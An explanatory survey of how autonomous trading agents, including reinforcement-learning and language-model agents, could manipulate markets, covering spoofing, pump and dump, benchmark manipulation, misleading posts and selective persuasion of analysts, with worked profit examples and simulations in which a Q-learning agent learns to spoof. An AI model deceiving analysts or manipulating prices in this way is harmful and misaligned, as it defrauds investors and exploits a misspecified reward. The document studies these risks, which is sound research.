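# Whether autonomous trading agents could manipulate markets or influence analysts

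## From forecasting prices to affecting them

A trading agent is software that chooses and carries out trades by itself to meet an objective, usually profit. Automated trading is common. Algorithms manage over half of the trading volume in US shares, according to *The Financial World of AI*, an article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Conventional trading programs follow rules that people wrote, but a newer kind works out its own strategy from experience, and nobody can be sure in advance what that strategy will be.

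A trading agent might manipulate the market. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) defines market manipulation as practices intended to distort a security's price temporarily, regardless of supply, demand or underlying worth. An agent might do this through its trades alone. If it can also write or talk, it might also do so by influencing people, including analysts, who study securities and issue forecasts or recommendations that investors use.

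"Ethical Issues for Autonomous Trading Agents" (2017), by the computer scientist Michael Wellman and the finance professor Uday Rajan, both at the University of Michigan, is an early statement of the concern. On the podcast Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), they introduced manipulation through the example of an arbitrage program, which profits from price differences for the same asset. If a share trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another, the program buys in the first, sells in the second and keeps $2. It could also create such price gaps without any change of objective. Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, slides for a talk, had already listed four levels of behaviour for such a program: searching passively for price gaps, widening them by moving the market, creating new ones, for example by inventing financial instruments, and, at the extreme, subverting markets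 maliciously.

### How an order moves a price

According to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010), more than half of the world's financial markets match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, the exchange's list of standing offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The bid is the highest price among the buy orders, the ask is the lowest price among the sell orders, and the mid price is halfway between them.

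Suppose a new buy order arrives. If its price limit reaches the ask, it trades at once with the orders waiting there, and traders call it a market order. If its limit is lower, it joins the book as a limit order and waits until somebody sells to its owner or the owner cancels it. Gould and colleagues work through a small book in which the bid starts at $1.50 and the ask at $1.53:

| Arriving order | Bid | Ask | Mid price |
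|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting book) | $1.50 | $1.53 | $1.515 |
| Buy 3 units at $1.48 | $1.50 | $1.53 | $1.515 |
| Buy 3 units at $1.51 | $1.51 | $1.53 | $1.520 |
| Buy 3 units at up to $1.55 | $1.50 | $1.54 | $1.520 |
| Buy 5 units at up to $1.55 | $1.50 | $1.55 | $1.525 |
| Sell 4 units at $1.47 or more | $1.48 | $1.53 | $1.505 |

The order for five units moves the price further than the order for three because it uses up more of the standing offers. For the same reason, prices move more easily when the order book is thin. *The Price Impact of Order Book Events* (2010) cites evidence that large price changes go with few outstanding orders. The third and fourth rows matter more for manipulation. Both orders raise the mid price by half a cent, but only the buyer who bids up to $1.55 buys anything. The buyer at $1.51 has moved the price with a bid that nobody has accepted yet and that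 the buyer can withdraw.

Besides these mechanical effects, other traders react to what they see. A large buyer may know something they don't, and sellers who suspect this raise their prices. *Models for the impact of all order book events* (2011) describes the resulting pressure, in which adding a buy limit order pushes the price up and cancelling it reduces that pressure.

The change in price that a trader's own orders cause is price impact. A simple model, of the kind that Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, use, looks like this:

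new price = old price + f(v) + random news

Here v is the amount the trader buys (negative for a sale), and f(v) has the same sign as v. For a trader too small to affect the price, f is close to zero.

### One objective, four action spaces

If a trading agent's reward is its position multiplied by the change in price, holding 1,000 shares through a rise of 50 cents earns it $500. The agent can increase its reward by holding the right position before the price moves, or by making the price move. Whether it can make the price move depends on its action space, the set of actions it can take.

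A forecast-only system predicts prices, and a person or a fixed rule decides what to buy. If the resulting trades are too small to move the price, better prediction is the only way to earn more.

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give this a precise form. They study digital platforms rather than traders, but the structure carries over. Write R(φ, θ) for the average error that a new predictor θ makes on data from a world in which an older predictor φ is in use. The error that θ makes once it is itself in use is then

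R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)]

The first term on the right measures how well θ fits the world as it is, and reducing it is learning. The bracketed term arises because deploying θ changes people's behaviour, and they call exploiting it steering. They define a firm's performative power as the largest average change it can cause in a population through any action open to it, and they prove that this power limits how much the firm can gain from steering. A firm with little performative power resembles a price-taker, the economist's term for a trader too small to affect the price. *Performative Prediction* (2023) says that a firm with none can only optimise against current conditions.

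So a pure forecaster is harmless in this respect only while few people act on its forecasts. If hundreds of funds buy because of the same published forecast of a price rise, their buying can help cause that rise. Competition weakens the effect. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, two firms offering perfectly interchangeable services are enough to reduce performative power to zero.

**Orders.** An agent that places its own orders faces a price change with two parts, outside news and its own impact. Impact alone is not yet profit. Suppose every 1,000 shares bought or sold moves the price by 10 cents. The agent buys 1,000 shares, lifting the price from $10.00 to $10.10 and paying $10.05 on average. It then sells them, pushes the price back down, and receives $10.05 on average. It has earned nothing and paid the fees. (An agent whose reward values its holdings at the latest price would, however,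 have recorded a paper profit of $50 right after buying. Careless accounting can reward price-pushing even where the market does not.)

To turn impact into money the agent needs something more, and each of the following supplies it differently.

- *Trade-based manipulation* is real buying or selling that moves a price so that the trader can profit from the distortion. An agent buys a thinly traded share until its price starts to climb; positive-feedback traders, who buy because prices have risen, carry it higher, and the agent sells to them.
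- *Spoofing* is placing orders one intends to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. An agent that wants to buy cheaply displays large sell orders, buys from the traders who take fright, and withdraws the display.
- *Benchmark manipulation* is moving a reference price because another contract pays out according to it. An agent loses $20,000 by buying heavily just before the market closes, and collects $200,000 on a contract tied to the closing price.

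Spoofing can be very fast. Wellman's slides reproduce a record from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of one of Michael Coscia's trading patterns. Coscia first places an order to buy 17 lots at 115.86. Over the next 231 milliseconds he adds three sell orders at slightly higher prices, for 261 lots in all. His buy order is filled almost immediately afterwards, and within about 30 milliseconds he has cancelled all three sell orders. He then reverses the pattern, selling the 17 lots at 115.88 with the help of buy orders for 309 lots that he also cancels. The full cycle takes 609 milliseconds.

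*Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020) uses a simulation to test how a trading strategy changes when orders affect prices. Mizuta, a researcher at a Japanese asset manager, ran the same search procedure for profitable sequences of trades under two conditions, without suggesting any strategy. When prices were fixed in advance, the procedure bought the asset below its underlying value, which is ordinary investing. When prices responded to its trades, it found that it could profit by pushing the price up and selling to trend-followers.

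When an agent can publish social media posts, commentary or research notes as well as place orders, a third part of the price change comes from the trades of people and other programs that read the text. This makes information-based manipulation possible, which is moving a price by spreading false or misleading statements. For example, an agent could sell a company's shares short, post an invented report of a product recall, and buy the shares back after they fall. Publishing also makes pump and dump much easier. In this scheme, a manipulator talks up or bids up an asset it already owns, then sells to those who followed. An agent could buy a small cryptocurrency, post enthusiastically about it from several accounts, and sell as others rush to buy.

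Pushing a price with purchases ties up money and exposes a trading agent to losses, whereas publishing another post costs almost nothing. The agent may also mislead readers without saying anything false, by publishing every favourable fact about its holdings and none of the unfavourable ones.

**Direct contact with people.** An agent with access to email, chat or a telephone line can also send figures to an analyst, answer a journalist's questions or reassure a worried investor. If it holds a company's shares, it might give an analyst a selective reading of the accounts, wait for an upgraded recommendation, and sell to the investors who act on it. One analyst can reach a large audience, and investors will probably trust a recommendation under the analyst's name more than an anonymous post. The agent can also adapt its case to the person and try again when an argument fails. Hardt and colleagues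 find that the ability to personalise increases performative power. This suggests that private persuasion could be stronger than broadcasting, though their result concerns predictions on platforms, not conversation.

### What does not count as manipulation

Nearly all trading moves prices a little. A pension fund that sells a large holding to pay its members pushes the price down, although it would much prefer not to, because it then receives less for each later share. An investor who buys after discovering that a company is worth more than people think pushes the price up, which is how prices come to reflect information. A rough way to distinguish such trades from manipulation is to ask whether the trade would still be worth making if the price did not respond to it. It would be for the pension fund and the informed investor, but not for someone buying only to set off a rally. This test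 is economic, and the law defines manipulation differently.

It also leaves hard cases, such as a fund that has good reasons to buy a share but chooses to do it in the last minute of the quarter, when a higher price makes its results look better. When Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge introduce Wellman and Rajan's paper in *Editor’s Introduction*, they note that regulators already struggle to separate legitimate innovation from manipulation, and that it is unclear what would count as an intention in an autonomous system.

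Hersch argues in *You Can Bluff but You Should Not Spoof* that speculative trading, unlike poker, serves an economic purpose beyond itself. The argument answers people who would defend spoofing as a kind of bluff, fair among players who know the game. It seems right as far as it goes, because people outside the game rely on the prices a spoofer distorts.

Collusion is distinct from manipulation. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for a European Central Bank forum, describes speculators who all receive information about an asset. If they trade on it aggressively, they reduce one another's profits, so they earn more when all of them hold back, though prices then reflect less of what they know. Economists call this tacit collusion when the speculators reach it without communication or agreement. It involves no false signal. Goldstein describes manipulation as pushing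 a price up or down and profiting as it returns, at the expense of traders who followed the move. Several agents may also collude by coordinating on a manipulation.

### How an agent could arrive at manipulation

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error towards whatever earns the most reward. Q-learning, the version Goldstein uses, keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run payoff for each action in each situation. One entry might cover "the price has just risen and I hold 500 shares: buy 100 more". After each trade the program updates the entry:

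new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest experience

"Latest experience" is the profit just made plus the table's highest payoff estimate for the new situation, usually discounted. The number α sets the weight given to this latest experience. If α is 0.1, an old estimate of 10 and a latest experience of 20 give a new estimate of 11. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another, more often early in training.

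The table does not record why an action made money. A dollar earned from a correct forecast and a dollar earned because the agent pushed the price up enter the same cell in the same way. Tsaknaki and colleagues connect this with reward misspecification, the general problem in machine learning that a reward may not capture everything its designers care about. A trader's employer wants profit within the rules, but the reward may include only the profit.

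The agent still has to discover that manipulation is profitable. Developers usually test trading programs by backtesting, which means replaying recorded prices that do not respond to the program's orders. Mizuta concludes that an agent which learns only in this way will not discover manipulation. But if the firm goes on training the agent with live results, or in a simulator where prices respond, the agent can learn how its orders move prices and could then discover manipulation.

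A language-model agent uses a large language model to plan and to act through tools. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, identifies four components: perception, memory, reasoning and execution. For example, the model might read the morning's news, retrieve notes on its earlier trades, write a plan and call a program that sends the order. With suitable tools, it can publish posts or send email just as easily.

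Backtesting is less reassuring for language models. A Q-learning agent starts with an empty table and has to find a pump and dump by trial and error. A language model's training text very probably includes explanations of how such schemes work, so the model could propose one immediately. But developers can also train it to refuse, and supervisors can read its written plans. Experiments are needed to show whether these safeguards outweigh the added risk.

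### Who brings the manipulation about

Manipulation by a trading agent can come about in three situations, and evidence about one of them often says little about the others.

In the simplest case, a person uses an agent to manipulate the market, for example by writing a spoofing program or telling a language-model agent to talk up a share. Azzutti and Stiehl (2021), in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, observe that using algorithms for unlawful ends is not new in finance. They worry about an agent that finds manipulation profitable and learns to do it without being asked.

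A firm that tolerates manipulation it could have found falls between the two. For example, a trading desk's agent might cancel nearly all its large orders just after its small ones trade. The profits are good, and no one investigates. Nobody at the firm designed the behaviour, but it shouldn't surprise them.

All three cases can look alike from outside the firm. A record such as Coscia's lists the orders, prices and times, and a learned strategy could in principle produce the same list. Telling the cases apart requires evidence from inside the firm: the program's code and training history, and what its supervisors saw and wrote to each other. Researchers rarely have such evidence. Goldstein notes that no available data show which market players rely on which algorithms, and gives this as a reason to study learning agents in simulated markets.

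## Economic theory on when manipulation pays

In trade-based manipulation, a trader buys an asset to push up its price, but must then sell to take the profit, which pushes the price back down. In 1991 Daniel Fischel and David Ross argued in the *Harvard Law Review* that this makes such manipulation self-deterring, so the law need not forbid it.

In *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) disagree with the argument that buying and selling shares to manipulate their price doesn't pay. They divide the argument into two claims. The first is that investors can easily replace a big company's shares with similar ones, so an order usually doesn't move the price. The second is that although a buyer may appear to have private knowledge, she will appear to have it when she sells too, so her sales will lower the price as much as her purchases raised it. On this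 view, she loses money on average because she buys at the ask and sells at the bid, and anyone who keeps trying to manipulate prices this way will eventually learn to stop.

If the argument that manipulation is unprofitable is right, a trading agent that learns from its profits and losses would learn to avoid it. Under conditions where manipulation does pay, the same learning would lead the agent towards it.

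### How far an order moves the price

The claim that orders do not move prices is the weaker of the two. Fox and colleagues reply that in an anonymous market, any order might come from someone who knows more than the dealer, so dealers have to react to every order.

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, turned this idea into a formula. His model has an insider who knows what an asset will turn out to be worth, noise traders who buy and sell at random, and market makers who set the price and trade with everyone else. The market makers see only the total of all orders. They can't tell the insider's purchases from the random ones, so they set the price at their best estimate of the asset's value given that total. If values and random orders follow normal distributions, the result is a straight line:

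price = p₀ + λ × (net number of shares bought)

Here p₀ is the price before trading and λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. Kyle also derives the size of λ:

λ = (standard deviation of the asset's value) ÷ (2 × standard deviation of noise trading)

If the standard deviation of the value is $4 and that of the noise traders' net orders is 20,000 shares, λ is $0.0001 per share, so a net purchase of 10,000 shares raises the price by $1. Market makers react more strongly when insiders may know a lot, and less strongly when there is enough random trading to hide insiders' orders. Kyle calls 1/λ the depth of the market, which here is 10,000 shares per dollar.

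A manipulator with no information can at best break even on average in this market. Suppose she buys 10,000 shares in one order and sells them in another. The whole purchase trades at the price it causes, so she pays $1 a share more than the starting price. Her sale takes the price back to where it began, so she loses $10,000 on average. Splitting the purchase and the sale into ten orders each reduces the loss to $1,000, and trading continuously in tiny amounts eliminates it. Fischel and Ross are therefore right that she can't profit, as long as λ stays constant.

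### Which impact rules rule out a profitable round trip

In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) worked out how much the possibility of manipulation depends on price impact being linear in trade size. They define a round trip as any series of trades that returns the trader to her initial holdings, and price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. They divide price impact into a permanent part, which carries over into later prices, and a temporary part, which affects only the trade itself.

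Their main result is that the permanent part of the price impact must be linear if the impact rule does not change over time. Buying twice as many shares must move the price twice as far, and selling a given number of shares must lower the price as much as buying that number raises it. Any other rule allows what they call quasi-arbitrage, a series of round trips whose expected profit grows without limit, both in dollars and relative to the risk. The temporary part can take more general shapes.

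The proof works by finding a strategy that exploits each departure from the rule:

- If purchases move the price more than sales do, the trader buys the same amount many times and then sells it in equal steps.
- If one large order moves the price more than several small ones of the same total size, she buys in large blocks and sells in small pieces.
- If large orders move it less than proportionately, she buys in small pieces and sells in large blocks.

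The gain from such a strategy grows with the square of the number of trades, while the losses on individual trades grow only in proportion to that number. A short round trip can therefore lose money in a market where a longer one makes money, so an agent that experimented with only a few trades at a time could easily miss the opportunity.

The price impact of an order can also change over time. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, a share starts at $10, each share bought in the first two periods raises the price by $1, and orders in the third period have no effect. A trader who buys one share at $11 and another at $12, then sells both at $12, makes $1. If she buys three shares in each of the first two periods, she makes $9. Pushing the price up while the market is thin and selling once it is deep is profitable, but doing so in the reverse order is not. In Kyle's model, an insider could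 make unlimited profits if depth ever increased, and Kyle concluded that depth cannot increase in equilibrium.

None of this proves that real markets are safe from manipulation. Huberman and Stanzl note that several empirical studies had estimated non-linear price impact, and that others had found purchases moving prices more than sales, or the reverse. Taken literally, those estimates mean that manipulation was feasible. But they may have been too crude, for example because they ignored changes in liquidity over time.

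The result also matters to anyone who builds an artificial market. Gatheral (2009), in *Price manipulation in models of the order book*, adds that the way an order's impact fades limits how a modeller can relate impact to order size. If impact fades exponentially, for instance, it must be linear in order size. A simulator with the wrong combination contains a free profit that doesn't exist in the market it imitates, and a learning agent may well find it.

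### When purchases move the price more than sales

Fox and colleagues give an example in which purchases move a share's price more than sales do. The bid is $10.00 and the ask is $10.10. A manipulator buys 10,000 shares at an average of $10.55, pushing the price up by about $1. He then sells them at an average of $10.75, which pushes the price only halfway back, and makes a $2,000 profit. The dealers who traded with him lose that $2,000, and they lose again when the price returns to its old level. They protect themselves by widening the gap between bid and ask, which raises costs for other traders.

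To profit, a manipulator must be able to predict when her purchases will raise the price more than her later sales lower it. Fox and colleagues describe one such opportunity just before a company announces its earnings. Dealers worry then that buyers have seen the figures, so they raise prices sharply in response to purchases. After the announcement they worry less, and the manipulator can sell with less effect on the price. But buying before the announcement without inside information is dangerous. If real insiders are selling, the manipulator has to buy a great many shares to move the price at all, and she holds all of them when the bad news arrives.

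A manipulator can also profit when an order book has few sell orders and many buy orders. Her purchases quickly use up the sell orders, raising the price, and the buy orders then absorb her sales. Much of the book is often hidden, so she has to test it by placing small orders and watching whether new orders replace the ones she has used up. Fox and colleagues cite evidence that such exploratory trading is common in commodity futures. Software seems well suited to it because it can repeat small tests in many markets and record the results.

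A more general argument also suggests that purchases can move prices more than sales do. People who need cash often have to sell at once, but buyers can usually wait. In the model in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* (Allen and Gorton, 1991), ordinary buyers therefore trade together, at times when they are less likely to meet an informed trader. A purchase at any other time is more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, so it moves the price further, and an uninformed trader can exploit the difference.

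Allen and Gale (1992), in *Stock-Price Manipulation*, proved that a manipulator with no inside information can profit even when every investor is rational, provided investors think the manipulator might be informed. Suppose, to simplify, that a share is worth $10, or $14 if the company has good news it has not yet announced. Investors notice that someone has bought a large block, and they know that three in four such buyers have heard good news, so they value the share at $13 on average. A manipulator who bought at about $11 before they noticed can then sell at $13, as long as informed buyers also often sell at that stage, so that her sale doesn't reveal that she had no news.

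The investors who buy from her are acting rationally. They gain $1 three times in four and lose $3 one time in four, so they break even on average. The manipulator profits only if enough large buyers have real news and investors can't tell her apart from them. If only one large buyer in four had real news, investors would value the share at $11 and she would gain nothing.

### Traders who follow the price

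De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1989) showed in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* that rational speculators can destabilise prices. When noise traders are positive-feedback traders, who buy as prices rise and sell as they fall, a speculator can profit by buying ahead of them. An earlier tradition in economics held that rational speculators stabilise prices by trading against noise traders.

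Suppose λ is $0.0001, as above, and every $1 rise leads trend-followers to buy 10,000 shares. A manipulator buys 10,000 shares in small pieces, raising the price from $10 to $11 and paying $10.50 on average. The trend-followers' purchases then push the price to $12. She sells her shares as the price falls back to $11, receiving $11.50 on average, and makes $10,000. Without the trend-followers, she would have made nothing. Mizuta's search procedure found this tactic in a simulated market.

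Stop-loss orders can have the same effect. A trader who has bet that a price will fall may limit her losses by leaving an order to buy if it rises above a certain level. As Fox and colleagues explain, a manipulator whose purchases push the price past that level triggers further buying that nobody has reconsidered in light of what has happened since the orders were placed. These orders are usually hidden, and finding a cluster of them can be expensive.

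The speculators in the model of De Long and his co-authors differ from manipulators in one respect, because they may simply expect prices to rise and buy early. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) extends the model with more trading dates and an additional piece of news. It identifies conditions under which rational speculation in a market with followers stabilizes prices, and others under which it destabilizes them.

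### Firms that learn from their share price

In the cases so far, the share's underlying value stays the same and the price eventually returns to it. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the allocational role of prices*, studied what happens when the price can change that value. In their model, share prices combine information from many investors, which managers can use when deciding whether to invest.

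A share might be worth $10, of which $1 comes from a factory that the company plans to build. A speculator who knows nothing about the factory sells the share short. The price falls, and the managers suspect that investors have learned something bad about the plan, so they cancel it. The share is now worth $9, and the speculator can buy it back for less than she sold it for. Her purchases will raise the price a little, but they won't lead the managers to revive the plan.

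This kind of manipulation works only when the speculator pushes the price down. If a speculator buys without information and managers respond to the rising price by building a factory they shouldn't have built, the company loses value while the speculator owns its shares.

This kind of manipulation requires managers who have not yet made a decision and who believe the market knows something they don't, so it is probably uncommon. It would also be very hard to detect, because the later price would appear to confirm that the seller was right.

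### Contracts tied to the price

A manipulator does not need a profitable round trip if she has another reason to want the price to move. Many futures contracts are cash-settled, which means that when the contract ends, one side pays the other an amount that depends on the market price at that moment, and nobody delivers the underlying oil or shares. Kumar and Seppi (1992), in *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"*, showed that even uninformed traders can expect a profit by taking a position in the futures and then trading the underlying asset to move the settlement price.

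The arithmetic is simple. A trader holds D contracts, each of which pays her $1 for every $1 rise in a share's price. Each share she buys raises the price by λ, so buying n shares just before settlement adds Dλn to what the contracts pay. Buying the shares and later reselling them costs her cn², where c measures how quickly trading costs grow with size. Her profit is

Dλn − cn²

Let D be 100,000, λ be $0.0001 and c be $0.0005.

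| Shares bought | Rise in price | Gain on contracts | Loss on shares | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $0.50 | $50,000 | $12,500 | $37,500 |
| 10,000 | $1.00 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 15,000 | $1.50 | $150,000 | $112,500 | $37,500 |
| 20,000 | $2.00 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| 25,000 | $2.50 | $250,000 | $312,500 | −$62,500 |

Each extra share adds Dλ, or $10, to her gain on the contracts and costs her 2cn, which rises as she buys more. Her profit is highest when the two are equal, at n = Dλ/(2c), or 10,000 shares. Buying that many moves the price by $1 and makes her $50,000 overall, after a $50,000 loss on the share trades.

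This example deliberately assumes high costs. To move the price by $1, the trader loses $5 on each share, five times the loss per share from buying in one order and selling in another in Kyle's model. Even so, buying 100 shares costs only $5 and earns $1,000 on the contracts. Without fixed costs or penalties, some amount of manipulation pays for any positive D, and the largest possible profit, D²λ²/4c, quadruples when D doubles.

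Here an agent earns more from its first small step, so trial and error should find this strategy much more easily than manipulation by round trip alone. With round trips alone, a short experiment can lose money even though a long one would be profitable.

*United States v. Mulheren*, which Fox and colleagues discuss, has the same structure. A trader bought 75,000 shares in a company, the price rose from $44.75 to $45, and he ended the day with a loss of $64,406. Minutes after his purchases, two other investors sold the company 6.7 million of its own shares at the market price, so the 25-cent rise was worth about $1.68 million to them. A jury convicted the trader, accepting that he had bought the shares as a favour to one of the investors, but an appeals court overturned the conviction.

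The other interest need not be a formal contract. *Outsized Arbitrage* (Makarov, 2020) studies a trader whose results matter at intermediate dates as well as in the long run. By enlarging a position in an illiquid market, the trader can prop up the position's recorded value through a bad period. A trading agent can do the same if its reward is calculated from the latest price of its holdings. If it already owns 100,000 shares, those shares serve as D, and the agent need not resell anything before the firm calculates the reward.

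The agent can also move an asset's price without trading that asset. Keller and Tseng (2026), in *An Infinite-Dimensional Insider Trading Game*, extend Kyle's model to many assets and derive how an order in one market affects prices there and in other markets. For example, buying one company's shares could raise the price of a competitor's if dealers think the buyer knows something about the whole industry.

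The Cato Institute's *Modern Energy Market Manipulation*, a review of a book by the economist Andrew Kleit, objects that two models of manipulation between linked markets seem to assume, without explaining why, that the manipulator's sales affect the price. The same objection applies to the worked example, which takes λ as given. Purchases raise the price because dealers usually don't know that the buyer has a contract to settle, and so must treat the buyer as possibly informed. If they did know, they would have no reason to raise the price for long. Kumar and Seppi's model includes this uncertainty.

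In their model, the profit from manipulation falls to zero as the number of manipulators grows, though an effect on market liquidity remains. They interpret manipulation as a kind of noise trading. In Kyle's formula, more noise trading means a smaller λ, so each order moves the price less. However, Zhang (2019), in *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets*, modeled traders who use cash-settled contracts to hedge risk and found that manipulation can make all of them worse off.

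### Statements that investors have reason to believe

Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, explain how someone with good but imperfect private information can repeatedly mislead the market by lying about a company. Even honest advisers make mistakes, so investors can't be sure that an adviser whose tip was wrong had lied, and they may keep listening.

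Suppose an honest adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reverses her tip one time in four, when she wants to trade against her audience, so she is right 65 per cent of the time. If investors initially think an adviser is equally likely to be either type, one wrong tip lowers their estimate of the chance that she is honest to 36 per cent. Three correct tips in a row then raise it back above half. If honest advisers were never wrong, a single wrong tip would prove that an adviser was dishonest.

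A manipulator has a reason to be truthful most of the time, since the occasional lie is worth more when people trust her. Benabou and Laroque conclude that it may be necessary to restrict insiders' trading where investors can't easily verify honesty.

A manipulator can also profit without lying. *Rumors* (Van Bommel, 2003) models an investor who has accurate information but too little money to exploit it fully, so she spreads a vague version of it. Suppose a company has good news that is equally likely to add $1, $3 or $5 to its $10 share price. She knows that the true figure is $1, buys at $10, and tells her followers only that the news is good. They push the price to $13, the average of the three possible prices. She sells, bets on a fall, and profits again when the price drops to $11. If the true figure had been $5, she would have kept her shares.

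Her followers have no reason to ignore her, because in equilibrium the rumours are informative and they profit from them on average. The losers are uninformed people who trade for other reasons. This makes the practice more durable than plain fraud, whose victims have good reason to leave.

Both models assume an audience that can judge the source, but rumours often circulate without a known author. HEC Paris' *Why Investors Trade Unverified Rumors* describes a model in which investors can reasonably believe such rumours anyway. An investor who knows something about a company's long-term value but wants to sell soon benefits from telling the truth, because doing so raises the price sooner. If enough anonymous tips come from such investors, people might also give some credence to false tips that an agent posts from new accounts. That inference goes beyond the model, which concerns honest sharing.

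### Which agents and markets are most exposed

Fischel and Ross's argument remains strong for an agent that trades a single asset in a deep market and has no other stake in its price. To profit, the agent would have to predict when purchases and sales will move the price by different amounts, and it would lose money on the test trades needed to learn this. Its chances improve when there are many trend-followers or stop-loss orders.

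An agent has much more to gain from manipulating a price if its firm holds contracts tied to that price. If trading costs rise in step with price impact, as they do in Kyle's model, the maximum profit in the worked example is proportional to D²λ, where D is the size of the contract position and λ is the price impact per unit traded. Thin markets, where λ is high, are then more attractive to a manipulator than deep ones, even though trading in them costs more. The markets most at risk are thin ones whose prices determine payments on a large volume of contracts elsewhere.

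How a contract settles also affects whether manipulation pays. Fox and colleagues suggest that a price averaged over a whole day's trading would have made the scheme alleged in *Mulheren* effectively impossible to carry out profitably. Suppose the contract in the worked example settled on the average of ten prices, and each distortion faded before the next price was recorded. The trader's best option at each price would be to buy 1,000 shares for a profit of $500, for a total of $5,000 instead of $50,000.

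Agents that both trade and publish are most dangerous where honest forecasts are often wrong, because investors there find it hardest to identify a lie. By Benabou and Laroque's reasoning, a firm could reduce the risk by preventing agents from trading on research they publish.

A firm also decides which profits count towards an agent's reward. If it judges the agent in the worked example only on its share trades, the agent records a $50,000 loss and learns to avoid those trades. If it judges the agent on the whole portfolio, the natural choice for a firm that wants its trades to work together, the agent records a $50,000 gain and learns to repeat the share trades.

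## Simulations with a single learning trader

Even where manipulation would be profitable, a program has to discover it by trying the right actions in the right order, and the profit must be large enough to distinguish from luck. Researchers study this in simulated markets, usually by putting one learning agent among simpler programs with fixed rules. The agents in these experiments can influence others only through their orders.

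### Whom a spoofer can mislead

Spoofing works only on traders who look at the order book. *Spoofing the Limit Order Book* (Wang and Wellman, 2017) simulates a market with 28 or 65 traders of two kinds. Zero-intelligence traders ignore the order book and set their prices at a random distance from a rough estimate of the asset's value. The others use recent orders to estimate how likely an order at each price is to trade, then choose the price with the best expected gain.

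Early in each run, a spoofer placed an order to buy 200 units just below the highest bid. By comparison, one side of the book held an average of only 12 units in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. Whenever the highest bid changed, the spoofer moved its order before anyone could sell to it. Wang and Wellman wrote this strategy by hand, so their experiment tests whether spoofing works but doesn't show whether software would learn to do it.

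Each comparison was run 20,000 times. The spoofer raised prices in every market where some traders read the order book, and the effect was larger in the smaller market. The effect kept growing when most traders read the book, because their higher bids reinforced one another's mistaken beliefs, but it faded when most traders ignored the book. There was no effect in a market made up only of zero-intelligence traders.

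Because traders might stop reading an order book that misleads them, Wang and Wellman looked for a new equilibrium, in which no trader could gain by switching strategy while the spoofer was active. Fewer traders read the book, but in most versions of the market some still did because it remained useful on the whole, so the spoofer still had traders to mislead.

The gain from spoofing was small, though. Wang and Wellman had the spoofer buy cheaply, spoof and then sell. In the smaller market this earned 206.1 on average, about 2 per cent more than the 201.8 earned by the same plan without spoofing. In the larger market it earned 50.5, about 9 per cent more than the 46.3 earned without spoofing. The gains were probably small because the other traders dealt in single units, so the spoofer couldn't sell much at the higher price. A learning agent would need a lot of experience to notice a difference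 of 2 per cent.

### From a ready-made spoof to a discovered one

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models spoofing as a kind of board game. The squares are levels of investment growth, and the trader moves between them by buying and selling two futures contracts in a rising market. One square is blocked, representing a contract that is currently hard to trade. The trader can make any of four honest moves, make a manipulative version of any of them, or do nothing. A manipulative move against the blocked square shifts the blockage elsewhere. The trader generally loses one point per move, honest or not, and gains one for reaching the target.

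From one square, the trader can reach the target in two steps by spoofing but needs four if it trades honestly, so spoofing is the only best move there. In six of the other seven squares, manipulative moves tie with honest ones because they take the same number of steps.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues then tried two remedies. When they raised the deduction for a manipulative move to 4.53 points, only honest moves remained optimal. Making spoofs unreliable worked less well, since manipulative moves were still among the best in several squares even when a spoof shifted the blockage only one time in ten. The higher deduction worked partly because it applied to every spoof. If a regulator caught only one spoof in twenty, the extra 3.53 points would have to become about 70 to have the same average effect.

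This experiment provides little evidence about whether an agent would discover spoofing. Its designers supplied the manipulative moves, set their effects, and calculated the best strategy from the known rules of the game. They also say they chose this board because manipulation might not be optimal on others. In a separate simulation using share indexes, spoofing returned 7.68 per cent over 92 days, against 6.85 per cent for honest trading and 5.83 per cent for buying and holding. But recorded prices cannot respond to a spoof, so this advantage also depends on the effect the designers assumed.

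*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) simulated a market with 500 zero-intelligence traders, 500 traders who bought below and sold above their own estimate of the asset's value, and ten fast traders who predicted price movements from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book. It also included a Q-learning agent with no built-in spoofing strategy. The agent's reward was its profit or loss in dollars each time it sold its shares, minus a small fee for every message it sent to the exchange.

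The agent received only seven yes-or-no facts as input, such as whether it held shares, whether it had open orders, and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It could buy at once, bid slightly below the market price, sell its shares, cancel its orders, renew a bid or do nothing. Its table needed at most 768 entries, one for each combination of the seven facts with each of the six actions.

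The agent can combine these actions into a spoof, although none of them is one on its own. While holding shares, it bids for more shares that it doesn't want. The fast traders treat the bids as real demand and push the price up, and the agent then sells its shares and cancels the bids. Byrd trained the agent for ten simulated days and found that it had learned to do this. With bids for 1,500 shares, it earned about $121,000 a day, compared with $89,000 for a spoofing program that Byrd wrote by hand. A version of the learner that could only trade immediately, and so could not spoof, earned $405.

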